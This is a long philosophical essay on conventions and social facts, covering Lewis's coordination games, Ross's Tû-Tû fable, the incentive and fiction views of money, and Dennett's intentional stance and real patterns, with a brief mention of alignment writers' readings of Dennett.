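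Now suppose passing safely on the right is worth 2, perhaps because most cars have the steering wheel on the left, while passing safely on the left is still worth 1. Keeping right is better if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so the threshold falls to one third. In general, if passing safely is worth *a* on the right and *b* on the left, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

A heavy penalty for failing to coordinate can raise the threshold. In one of Lewis's examples, a person who chooses the first option gets 3 if their partner also chooses it, but loses 26 if the partner does not. A person who chooses the second option gets 1 if their partner also chooses it, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the partner chooses the first option, then the first option is better only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.9. Two people who are each 80 per cent confident that the other will choose the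 first option will therefore choose the second, although both would do better if they both chose the first.

A convention can be arbitrary in origin and still leave an individual no real choice. When the payoffs are equal, nothing about roads or cars favours either side. If slightly more than half of the early drivers happen to keep right, each newcomer who notices has a reason to do the same, and doing so gives the next newcomer more evidence. Once 99 per cent keep right, the average payoff is 0.99 for keeping right and 0.01 for keeping left. The same pressure can preserve an inferior convention. If everyone keeps left in the version where the payoff for all keeping right is 2, a driver who moves to the right alone gets 0 instead of 1.

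Unequal payoffs make a convention less arbitrary. Suppose every initial share of right-hand drivers is equally likely, and everyone then chooses the best side given that share. In the version where driving on the right has a payoff of 2, everyone ends up on the right from two thirds of the starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on how likely a solution is to emerge or persist. One of them, Cailin O'Connor, concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

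Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Head-on collisions were as dangerous as before, but drivers had to change how they expected each other to drive. In the game with equal payoffs, all drivers had to go, at the same time, from expecting almost no one to keep right to expecting more than half to do so. Persuading drivers one by one that the right was better would not have worked, because even a convinced driver had to keep left until the others moved. A publicly announced date can solve this problem, since each driver can see that the others have heard it too.

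A new traffic law also works mainly by changing expectations. Lewis argues that the American highway patrol gives people an additional reason to keep right, but not the decisive one. He would drive on the left, despite the patrol, if he expected everyone else to do so. By the same reasoning, a Swede who expected all other drivers to ignore the new law would have been safer ignoring it too.

### Whether people must understand their own conventions

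Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that Lewis credits people with too much insight into what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The members know of no alternative, but their language is surely as conventional as anyone else's. Burge thought that conventions are arbitrary because they arose by historical accident and because people could have learned, with about the same effort, an incompatible practice that served roughly the same purpose.

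Lewis's 1976 paper never mentions Burge, but it contains a partial answer to him. Lewis was replying to Jamieson, who had suggested that the Nayar of Malabar never considered any alternative to their marriage customs. Lewis answers that people can have preferences about things they have never considered. Jamieson had probably never compared a cold beer with a poke in the eye with a burnt stick, yet he surely preferred the beer. Similarly, the members of Burge's society might prefer to speak as their neighbours do, whatever language that is, even if they have never considered speaking differently.

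That reply works better for people who have never thought of an alternative than for people who deny that one is possible. Burge's believers would need to share knowledge of one another's preferences about something they all think cannot happen. Vromen's weaker standard may not help either, since people who were raised on this doctrine and have never heard a foreign word may have no reason to believe anything else. Burge seems to be right about this case, so a whole community can be mistaken about whether one of its practices is a convention, even though a foreign visitor would know better. Thomasson's point that a community cannot be wrong about which rules it accepts does not rule out this mistake.

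In *Conventions without knowledge of conformity*, Stotts (2023) argues more broadly that a theory of convention should not even require people to know that they and others conform, because this requirement excludes some paradigm cases.

On Ruth Millikan's account, conventions don't require shared knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is a precedent for it. Copying alone does not make a pattern conventional. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar by putting it in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, and people elsewhere could discover it for themselves. When children say "gesundheit" after a sneeze because their parents did, they are following a convention. People who conform without thinking could have as many conventions of this kind as people who reason strategically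 about what others will do.

Lewis had already argued that habit and expectation are compatible explanations. We eat soup with a spoon out of habit, he says, but the habit lasts only because we expect others to use spoons and prefer to eat as they do. If he expected everyone else to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, he would immediately think of other ways to eat it and could probably break the habit. Lewis therefore cannot count saying "gesundheit" as a convention for someone who would go on saying it even if everybody else stopped, though Millikan can.

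Experiments provide some support for both. In a 2018 study by Justin Bruner and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players had to communicate using signals with no fixed meaning. Their behaviour fitted a simple model in which successful strategies spread and nobody reasons about anyone else's beliefs. In 2023, however, Robert Hawkins and colleagues found that a model with more sophisticated reasoning could explain things that are otherwise puzzling, such as the special expressions people develop with particular partners. Some conventions can apparently arise with very little thought, as Millikan's account allows, but others seem to require more.

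### What others may demand

Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis leaves out what people are entitled to expect of each other. Two people travelling together are responsible for not losing each other in a crowd, and one may fairly complain if the other wanders off, whereas strangers who share a seat on a train owe each other very little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gilbert thinks a convention is a principle of action that a group has jointly accepted, so that each member regards it as binding on all of them and may rebuke anyone who breaks it. On this view, a convention can exist even if few people follow it. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties although hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because too few people conform.

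Lewis anticipated part of this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention exists, each person can see that others expect and want them to conform, and conforming also serves their own preferences. Lewis thinks that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and those of others. Someone who doesn't will seem unreasonable, and others are likely to reproach or distrust them.

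Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency. Rational people could follow a convention of Lewis's kind without regarding it as a norm or rebuking anyone who broke it. *Convention for One* describes an extreme case, in which Kate tips over her medicine bottle at night to remind herself that she has taken her pill. The signal is arbitrary, since an upright bottle could have meant the same thing, and it coordinates the earlier Kate with the later one. But she would do nothing wrong by changing it. Gilbert later accepted that Lewis's account may suit some social phenomena, while hers suits others.

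Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, doubts that Lewis was merely analysing the everyday concept and thinks Lewis's theory should be tested against data. He concludes that the theory misses an important aspect of real conventions. It seems best to treat the regularity and the entitlement to rebuke as two separate facts. Counting thank-you notes would not show that people are entitled to rebuke someone who fails to send one, and anyone who relied on an etiquette book to predict the count would guess far too high.

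### Money, manners and words

Lewis describes a medium of exchange as whatever traders in a population conventionally accept in return for goods and services. A trader who accepts something that others refuse can't spend it, and refusing what others accept inconveniences him and his customers. So whether it makes sense to take gold, US notes or goats depends on what the others will take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that prisoners of war have settled on a currency, such as cigarettes, with nobody in charge.

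Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, argues that Lewis's account of convention may suit particular currencies but does not apply to money itself. The Netherlands once had coins and notes for 1, 2.5, 10 and 25 guilders, and now has them for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 euros. These denominations could easily have been different. But he argues that nothing could be money without certain causal powers, such as the power to pay for things or to serve as a unit of account. Money has these powers because of a larger structure of markets, contracts, banks and property rights.

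Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Money can necessarily be used to make payments, but a rule of the road also necessarily tells drivers where to drive, and the choice of side is still conventional. Lewis similarly denied that we have a convention *that* we accept our media of exchange, because every population accepts its own by definition. The convention is to accept these particular things as media of exchange.

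Using money at all may itself be a convention. Lewis thought that we have a convention of exchanging goods for US currency, and that barter is one alternative to it. Barter is far less convenient, but his definition requires only that people would prefer to barter if almost everyone else did. They probably would, since nobody would take their money. By that test, using money is a convention. But Mäki is right that a convention of accepting certain tokens does not by itself provide the banks and courts that a modern currency relies on.

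Table manners are a less clear case. Lewis counts eating soup with a spoon as a convention because people prefer to eat as others do. Millikan would not count it to the extent that people copy it because spoons work well for soup. Her own example of a convention is eating with chopsticks in the East and forks in the West, where following precedent is practical because those are the utensils at hand.

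Manners also pose a problem for Lewis's fourth condition, that everyone prefers everyone else to conform. A diner may want to eat like the rest of the table without caring how anyone else eats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Wayne Davis, that we don't usually care how other people dress. Several of Lewis's successors have dropped the condition. Their definitions cover more of etiquette, as well as some practices that involve conflict, such as leaving a disputed item with whoever already has it.

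Almost everyone agrees that the link between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary. To explain how an arbitrary signal acquires a meaning, Lewis used the story of Paul Revere, who had to learn from lanterns in a belfry whether the British soldiers were staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. The man in the belfry could show no lantern, one or two, so there were six ways to pair the three signals with the three situations. Any of the six would have worked if both men had used it.

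Extending this to a whole language is harder. In 1975 Lewis proposed that people use a language when they have a convention of being truthful and trusting in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful means uttering a sentence only if you believe what it means. Being trusting means believing what the sentences you hear mean. Since believing is not an action, Lewis had to widen his definition of convention to include regularities of belief. Under the new definition, expecting others to conform must give everyone a good reason to conform too, and that reason can be evidence that something is true.

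According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics raise two main problems. The first is lying. Nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash, but speakers often want to deceive, and a liar who expects others to be trusting has a reason not to be truthful. The second is that some sentences are so long or convoluted that nobody would normally say them. If somebody did, listeners would suspect a joke or a bet, so a habit of trust cannot fix what such a sentence means. Its meaning comes from its words and grammar, which suggests that the basic conventions concern words. Noam Chomsky goes further, treating language as a system of rules in each speaker's mind and denying that convention is fundamental to it. The meaning of a single word is therefore a much safer example of a convention than the workings of a whole language.

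### What an outside observer can check

Conformity is the easiest part to check, because an observer can count how often people follow the pattern. Knowing which pattern they are following is harder. If Ann telephones Ben, the line goes dead and Ann rings back, her call fits both "the original caller rings back" and "Ann rings back". Lewis notes that a precedent can always be extended in countless ways, and that people still coordinate because they mostly notice the same similarities. An observer who does not share their sense of what is similar needs more varied cases, such as dropped calls that Ben made to Ann.

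People's expectations show in the risks they take. A driver who rounds a blind bend on the right at full speed is betting his life that oncoming drivers will keep right too. The observer can also ask him what he expects.

Seeing how people behave when others do something different helps show whether their preferences are conditional. An American who starts driving on the left after landing in Britain probably never preferred driving on the right for its own sake. This evidence is limited because Lewis's definition concerns the preferences people have now, and a change of circumstances may alter them. Lewis gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to be tied to the mast if he was going to hear the Sirens, but knew that once he heard them he would want to be free.

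Whether an alternative would have served is a fact about the world, and an observer can investigate it by comparing societies, without asking the participants. If a neighbouring country drives on the left and gets along just as well, driving on the right is arbitrary, whatever the people who do it believe. Millikan's account suggests a further check. If unconnected societies keep arriving at the same practice, as they might with using hot water to open stuck jars, the practice probably persists because it works. To find out whether there is also a norm, the observer can watch how people treat someone who breaks the pattern, and whether that person apologises or is merely puzzled.

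No observation could confirm every level of common knowledge, but an observer can establish whether the evidence was public, for example whether people learned the practice on an open road or heard it announced while they were together.

Behaviour alone may not even show who is party to a convention. Lewis describes a boss who uses a programmed machine to address his envelopes and wants the addresses spaced in whatever way is usual. The machine's envelopes conform perfectly, but Lewis says that the boss belongs to the population that has the convention and the machine does not. To discover this, an observer would have to find out whose preference would change the spacing if the usual practice changed.

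## Arguments that social facts are fictions or shorthand

An observer could make all of these checks and still say that he had found only people with habits, expectations and preferences, and that "money" and "ownership" are just ways of talking. One version of this view holds that words such as "ownership" abbreviate a long list of rules and name nothing. Another holds that money is real but is only people's incentives to collect certain objects. The most radical version holds that money is a story many people share, like gods and novels.

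### Ownership as a middle term

In *Tû-Tû*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross describes an imaginary tribe whose members "become tû-tû" if they kill a totem animal or eat food prepared for the chief. They think of tû-tû as a kind of infection that clings to the offender and threatens the whole community, so the offender has to go through a purification ceremony. Ross calls the tribe the Noît-cif and puts it on the Noîsulli Islands, names that read backwards as "fiction" and "illusion".

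There is no infection, and Ross thinks the word "tû-tû" stands for nothing. But the tribe's rules still work. If anyone who eats the chief's food is tû-tû, and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification, then anyone who eats the food must undergo purification. That follows even if "tû-tû" is meaningless. Ross then admits that the fable is about our own legal language. Lawyers say that a loan creates a claim, and that if there is a claim, the borrower must pay on the due date. They could leave out the claim and say that anyone who takes out a loan must pay on the due date.

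Ross argues that "tû-tû" has no meaning of its own. If it meant having broken a taboo, the first rule would mean only that a person who has eaten the chief's food has broken a taboo, which is trivial. If it meant being subject to purification, the second rule would be trivial instead. If it meant different things in the two rules, they would no longer combine to give a conclusion. Ross infers that "ownership" has no meaning of its own either.

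He still thinks lawyers should keep the word, because it lets them state the law in fewer rules. Suppose the law recognises six ways of acquiring a thing: purchase, inheritance, exchange, long possession, winning a bet and seizure for an unpaid debt. Suppose also that each entitles the person to do the same five things: use the thing, sell it, give it away, recover it from anyone who takes it, and claim damages from anyone who harms it. Without the word "owner", the law needs a separate rule for each pairing, such as "whoever inherits a thing may sell it", which makes 6 × 5 = 30 rules. With the word, it needs six rules about who becomes an owner and five about what owners may do, or 11 in all. A seventh way of acquiring things would add five rules to the first system and one to the second.

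Linking *n* grounds to *p* consequences takes *n* × *p* direct rules, or *n* + *p* rules with a middle term. The middle term shortens the list only if (*n* − 1)(*p* − 1) is greater than 1. For example, linking three taboos to a single ceremony takes three direct rules, but four with "tû-tû" as the middle term.

A term that saves this many rules can still reflect a fact about the legal system. The 11 rules can replace the 30 only because every way of acquiring a thing has the same five legal consequences. If the legislature let people sell what they had bought but not what they had inherited, the 11 rules would misdescribe the law. But saving rules does not prove that what people imagine when they use the word exists. With enough taboos and penalties, "tû-tû" would save just as many rules, even though the infection people imagine would still not exist.

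Brożek, in *On tû-tû*, replies that by Ross's argument almost any word would refer to nothing. Mangoes are food, and a community may have a norm that people should share food. "Food" is then a middle term between mangoes and sharing, so by Ross's reasoning it refers to nothing, yet Ross plainly thought that food exists. Brożek seems right to conclude that the argument shows only that someone who already believes in a purely physical world can consistently treat ownership as a device for presenting rules.

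Brożek also thinks such concepts help people deal with new cases. For example, legislators who want to regulate intellectual property can adapt the existing model of ownership instead of starting from nothing. His other example is less convincing. Tribal elders have to judge a man who killed an animal that was not a totem but was the chief's only source of meat. Brożek says the concept of tû-tû would guide them towards purification. But elders who had only the direct rules could also notice that killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food both lead to purification.

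Ross thinks the word "tû-tû" refers to nothing, but he allows that the sentence "He is tû-tû" can be true. It is true if the man has broken a taboo and the community would probably punish him for skipping the ceremony, so members of the tribe can argue sensibly about who is tû-tû. A Swedish missionary in the fable tells the tribe that tû-tû is nothing and condemns everyone who goes on using the word. In a footnote, Ross identifies him as the jurist Anders Vilhelm Lundstedt, who held that rights do not exist and that people who talk about them are talking nonsense. Ross agrees with Lundstedt that the tangible part of a right is its holder's power to get courts and officials to act, but not that people should therefore stop saying who has which rights.

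### Institutions as incentives

Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, try to do without Searle's collective acceptance and constitutive rules. In their example, two castaways quarrel, and Alex threatens to beat Bob up if he enters one half of the island. Bob makes the same threat about the other half. If both threats are credible, each man keeps to his own side and the island has a border. Neither has formed any intention about what "we" accept, and both can understand the situation in terms of where the line is and how likely they are to be beaten up for crossing it.

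Smit and colleagues propose replacing "X counts as Y in context C" with the view that an institutional object is one towards which people have an incentive to act in a certain way. A traffic light, for example, is an object that drivers have an incentive to stop at when it shows red. The incentive may come from a threat, a law, a custom or a moral belief, as long as human action or belief creates it.

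They cite the "Cod Wars" as a real case. Iceland declared an exclusive economic zone of 12 nautical miles in 1958, and extended it to 50 miles in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Britain did not recognise these claims, and the two navies confronted each other until Britain agreed to withdraw its fishing boats to improve relations with a NATO ally. The case shows that one side can start creating a boundary alone, but it doesn't settle which theory is right, since Searle could say the boundary was secure only once Britain accepted it.

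Their account of money begins with a third castaway, Carol. The islanders barter, and nobody smokes. One day Alex, who used to ask a chicken for three shirts, announces that he will take 20 cigarettes instead. Bob and Carol now have a reason to accept cigarettes, since they can use them to buy things from him, and this gives Alex more reason to accept cigarettes too. Alex could also have started a currency by force, by printing notes and threatening to lash anyone who failed to hand over 50 of them at the end of each year. People might keep using the notes after his death, because by then each would accept them in order to buy things from the others.

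Smit and colleagues think people can keep talking about money. They compare such talk to saying that the sun rises, which is useful and harmless as long as nobody bases a theory of the cosmos on it. *Developing the incentivized action view of institutional reality* (2014) extends the account to property, promises and companies.

Larue objects that incentives presuppose the institutions they are supposed to explain, because nothing about the colour red gives a driver a reason to stop. This is a little unfair, since Smit and colleagues trace the incentive to punishment and custom. The objection has more force against their account of money. They admit that even a simple definition of money has to mention buying and selling, which are institutional, and *What is Money?* does not fully translate these into non-institutional terms. If Bob hands over cigarettes and carries off a chicken, he has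 bought it only if he now owns it, and ownership is also institutional.

Their broad notion of an incentive causes another problem. Larue reports Searle's point that people often keep promises when it is not in their interest, and observe speed limits when there are no police about. Smit and colleagues can answer that conscience is an incentive too, since they say that having an incentive means having "some reason for action, whatever this may be" (quoted in Hindriks, *The Social Ontology of Money*). This answers Searle's examples but makes the reduction harder to carry out. Suppose a woman finds a wallet when nobody is looking and returns it because it belongs to someone else. Her reason involves ownership, and a full reduction would have to restate it without that concept. Fear of a beating is easy to restate this way, but respect for property is much harder. In *Rules, Incentivization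 and the Ontology of Human Society*, Guzmán and Frasser (2017) find the two approaches about equally good at describing institutions, but they too argue for keeping rules.

Hindriks gives a third account. Like Searle in his later work, he takes money in a bank account to be a power that its holder has, but he thinks that a banknote is itself money. If a man renounces his savings and throws the banknotes into the air, nobody has the power to spend them until someone catches them, but they are still money.

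Smit and colleagues think even banknotes are only records of money, because people with perfect memories could trade without them. Hindriks replies that such people could also play chess without a board, and that this does not show that a wooden chessboard isn't really a chessboard.

The three accounts disagree about cases where people still accept something as money but have no incentive to acquire it. After hyperinflation, for example, a currency may still be legal tender and people may still call it money, though no shop will take it. On Searle's account it is still money, because it has kept its status, but it works badly. On the incentive account it stops being money when people no longer have a reason to acquire it for exchange. Smit and colleagues say that the Zimbabwean dollar was still money in 2009, with inflation running into the millions, because the government paid soldiers in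 it, accepted it for taxes and made it illegal to refuse. Their account suggests that it would have ceased to be money without those measures. Hindriks defines money by the power to change who owns what, provided that the other party is willing to sell, which suggests that a worthless note is still money even though its holder can find no seller.

Suppose that the islanders all collect cigarettes to trade with, but nobody thinks the cigarettes have any special status. For Smit and colleagues, the cigarettes are money. Searle would say that the islanders have at most a convention, like two rowers keeping time, because the cigarettes give nobody any rights or duties. On Hindriks's definition, whether the cigarettes are money depends on whether the islanders have property, because without it a buyer can get a chicken but not own it.

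Tracking acceptance and incentives separately would help a forecaster. During a hyperinflation, a debtor might pay off an old mortgage with notes that a baker refuses. Searle's account explains why the notes still settle the debt, while the incentive account explains why the baker won't take them.

### Money as a shared story

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the comparison with fiction in *Sapiens* (2014). He argues that very large numbers of strangers can cooperate because they believe in things that exist only in their shared imagination, such as gods, nations, money, human rights and the car company Peugeot. In his view, people sincerely believe in these things rather than lying about them, and their belief has real effects. In *Nexus* (2024) he describes such things as a third, "intersubjective" level of reality, alongside the objective world and private experience. His position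 is close in substance to Searle's, although he calls these things stories.

A stricter fictionalist would say that "Ann owes Ben twenty dollars" is false, just as it is false that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Each is true only according to a story. The best argument for this view may be that children can easily play shop, using leaves as money to buy mud pies. Nobody thinks the leaves are really money, and adults with banknotes seem to be doing the same thing in larger numbers and more seriously.

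But if the children start giving up real sweets for leaves, save leaves from one day to the next and complain when somebody refuses them, the leaves have become a small currency, as cigarettes did among prisoners of war. The difference is that the children are now making the exchanges rather than acting them out.

People can be wrong about a story as well as about a debt. A reader who says Holmes lived in Downing Street is mistaken. But where the text of a story doesn't settle a question, there is no fact to find. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in another, and no investigation could discover where it really was. By contrast, if Ann remembers borrowing twenty dollars from Ben and he remembers lending her thirty, they can look for the receipt, and it may show that both are wrong. Ben can cancel the debt, but only because he is the creditor,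 and neither of them can change the amount by giving a different account of the loan.

If Ann ignores her debt, Ben can take her to court and officials may seize her property, whereas ignoring a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes has no such consequences. But penalties alone do not show that debts are real, since communities have also punished people for ignoring gods. Harari's list groups together things that need different treatment. A god who made the world would have to exist whether or not anyone worshipped him, so worship cannot make him exist. A debt requires only that certain events took place and that people accept rules under which those events create an obligation, so acceptance can help to make Ann a debtor. Nations involve both kinds of claim. A nation's founding legend may be false even though it is true that a particular person is one of its citizens.

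In *Nexus*, Harari extends the idea to what he calls inter-computer realities, which exist in the communication between computers. His examples include a website's rank in Google's search results and the creatures in the game Pokémon Go. The word "fiction" fits a search rank even less well. The site's owner can be wrong about the rank, and may lose most of his customers if it falls from first to fiftieth, even if none of them has ever heard of search ranks. The Pokémon creature is fictional, but it is a fact that the game has placed it in a certain park, and a player who goes to the wrong park will not find it.

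### Deciding what a construct is

The forum essay *Society is a social construct, pace Arrow* argues that if a thing has no underlying reality, "we are allowed to decide what we want it to do for us". Its example is what society prefers. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The essay concludes that "society prefers X" is partly arbitrary and always contains a hidden choice of definition.

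A guild with three members shows what is right about this view. The first member ranks three plans A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the guild prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no plan beats both of the others. If the rules require a vote between A and B first, and then between the winner and C, the guild adopts C. If the first vote is between B and C, and the winner then faces A, it adopts A. No further fact about the guild makes either plan its true preference.

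Yet once the guild has adopted an order of voting, which plan won is settled, and a member who reports the wrong one is mistaken. The "we" in the essay's argument should also be read as the whole guild, because the guild can change its procedure but a single member can't do so by thinking about it differently.

The essay defends the argument with the constitutional provision that Congress "shall consist of" a Senate and a House of Representatives. It argues that someone might prefer one house or three without being wrong about any underlying reality. A commenter replies that anyone can go to Washington and see whether Congress meets in two houses, and that a person who has read the provision will correctly predict that it does. The commenter adds that a law sometimes fails to predict practice, as when police enforce traffic rules only against black drivers. Both are partly right, because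 the provision lays down a rule that people may wish to change, but whether Congress follows that rule is a fact they can check.

### Whether Searle has room for money

Searle holds that institutional facts are genuine facts, though he admits that there is "a sort of magic" in the way people create them. He also says that the world consists entirely of physical particles in fields of force. Baker argues in *Just What is Social Ontology?* that these claims are incompatible. If social phenomena add something to the particles, the world does not consist entirely of particles. If they add nothing, listing money as well as particles is redundant, like listing heat as well as molecular motion.

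Baker rejects the claim that there is nothing but particles. On her view, a piece of sheepskin in the right circumstances *constitutes* a diploma, a new thing with powers the sheepskin lacked. She also thinks universities and marriages belong in a complete inventory of the world, because we can't reduce them to anything else or do without them. She points out that the university confers a degree, while the person who hands over the diploma only represents the university.

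Searle would reply that he never meant to add any objects. In a passage that Smit and colleagues quote, he says that one object is both a piece of paper and a dollar bill, but that these are different facts about it. This helps with banknotes, but Baker's question still applies to the facts. If the second fact is something beyond the physical facts, Searle needs to explain how a purely physical world comes to include it.

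He could also accept that money adds nothing to the particles, and he would give up less by doing so than Baker suggests. Heat may be redundant in an inventory that already includes molecular motion, but a hot stove still burns people. To *reduce* heat to molecular motion is to say what heat is, and claims about heat can be as true as before. Astronomers, by contrast, *eliminated* Vulcan, the supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, and rejected every claim about where it was.

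Even if Ross's account or that of Smit and colleagues succeeded completely, it would reduce social facts to other facts without eliminating them. If owning a house consists in the application of 11 rules, or in other people's incentives to keep out, then some people own houses, and a careful investigator can find out who they are. Eliminating ownership would require the further claim that nothing satisfies the rules or provides the incentives, and neither account gives any reason to believe that. Lundstedt drew the stronger conclusion anyway, and Ross's fable of the missionary illustrates the mistake. The missionary is right that there is no infection, but a visitor who ate the chief's food and skipped the ceremony on the missionary's advice might well be killed.

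## Whether an outside intelligence would need these concepts

An intelligence that could follow every particle on Ross's island could predict the visitor's death without the word "tû-tû", by tracing the meal, the activity in the islanders' brains and the path of the spear. So even if social facts reduce to physical ones, money and marriage might still be patterns that only creatures like us would pick out, because we cannot calculate the physics fast enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced the same objection about beliefs, and discussions of it usually start with his answer.

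### The Martian and the stockbroker

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A physicist can work from what it is made of. The owner of an alarm clock can ignore the springs or chips inside and assume that it will ring when set to ring. A chess player can assume that an opponent wants to win and knows the position, which usually narrows a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen likely ones. Dennett calls the third method the *intentional stance*, and holds that to have beliefs is simply to be something whose behaviour this method reliably predicts.

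Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief relative to the observer. He imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids. They can calculate days ahead what ink marks will record the closing level of the Dow Jones, without needing to suppose that a broker wants anything. If such Martians could exist, it seems we have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as ourselves.

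Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing a real pattern. They can predict each movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they don't see that the market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if a different broker had placed it. Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. Nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices would fit the same socket and do the same job, and he thinks society has "societal sockets" that different ways of placing the order would fit equally well.

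Although Dennett is defending beliefs, his example depends on an institution. A phone call and a typed message have little in common physically, but they are interchangeable because the rules of the stock exchange count both as orders for the same shares. A Martian who had learned only that humans have beliefs and desires would still not know which movements were interchangeable, or that a nod may be a bid inside an auction room and only a greeting outside.

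A defender of the Martian could say that it can discover all this by rerunning its simulation with different finger movements and finding that the market does the same thing. But it would then be sorting movements by their effect on the market, and the resulting group would more or less match our concept of an order for 500 shares. The Martian can do without the concept only if it never asks what would have happened if the finger movements had been different.

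The concepts also greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict what people will do. In another of Dennett's stories, a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Martian would be unable to explain how the human made the prediction without these calculations.

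Dennett notices a flaw in this story. A Martian who competes with a human at making predictions already treats the human as believing things and wanting to win. He concludes that Martians might not apply the concepts of belief and desire to us but must have them, because beings who observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and aims. This argument is harder to extend to social facts. Martians who bet with each other have at least one institution, but an intelligence that had never met another could have beliefs and goals without any notion of a debt or a queue, and would have to learn those concepts from us.

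Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, read Dennett as more of a relativist than he was. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that it is an objective matter how well the intentional stance models the system from a given observer's point of view. The AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised this as meaning that humans may not look like agents to superintelligent Martians. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading but wanted to discourage it. He thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would work if they did is a fact. On this view, a Martian may have no use for the concept of money, but it is still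 a fact that a forecaster who used it would do well.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett's criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991) is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He printed several pictures of 900 dots, each showing five black bars, and had a program spoil them with different amounts of random error. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An almost clean picture has a much shorter description: each row is ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. Giving each picture a name does not count as a shortcut, because telling all the possible pictures apart by name would also take 900 bits.

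The same test works for a convention. Suppose an observer records which side of the road each of 1,000 drivers keeps to. The plain list takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose that keeping right is the convention and that each driver has a 1 per cent chance of deviating, independently of the others. The observer can state the usual side in one bit and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to number any of the drivers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten exceptions cost about 100 bits. A more efficient code does better still. If a share *q* of drivers deviate at random, the smallest possible average cost per driver is

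*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits.

For *q* = 0.01 this is about 0.081 bits per driver, or 81 bits for 1,000 drivers. Adding the one bit for the usual side gives 82. This assumes that whoever reads the description already knows the code and the rate of deviation. Explaining these would take more bits, but the number of extra bits would hardly grow with the number of drivers.

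| Share of drivers who deviate | Bits needed for 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 82 |
| 10 per cent | 470 |
| 25 per cent | 812 |
| 50 per cent | 1,001 |

The drivers in the last row follow no convention, and mentioning one makes the description a bit longer than the plain list. Dennett found the same with his most heavily spoiled picture. An observer therefore cannot shorten the list just by imagining a convention, because the saving depends on what the drivers do.

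A pattern can pass this test even when the observer already knows all the physics. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. This rule is the world's entire physics, yet some shapes crawl across the grid, and it is possible in principle to build a computer out of them that plays chess. Such a machine might need around ten trillion cells, and someone who had never heard of chess would see only flickering dots. An observer could predict the machine's next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, but one who guessed that it was playing chess could often work out the move in their head, at a small risk of error.

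The most serious limit of compression as a test of social facts is that somebody has to choose the data. Suppose the road runs from east to west, and the observer records only whether each car is north or south of the centre line. Eastbound drivers who keep right are on the south side, and westbound drivers on the north. With equal traffic each way, the list looks like 1,000 coin tosses and cannot be shortened. If the observer also records which way each car is heading, the two lists take 2,000 bits in full, but only about 1,082 with the rule "keep right". The convention exists in both cases, but the first list omits the cars' directions, which an observer needs to detect it. Dennett similarly argues that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that are invisible to us.

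A pattern with a short description also isn't necessarily social. A list of which side of the chest people's hearts are on would compress even better than the list of drivers, though nobody's expectations keep hearts on the left. And observers often don't need an exact record. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that reproducing a particular random sequence is much harder than reproducing its statistics. One can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. An insurer that wants to know how many drivers will deviate next year can use the 1 per cent figure and ignore the names.

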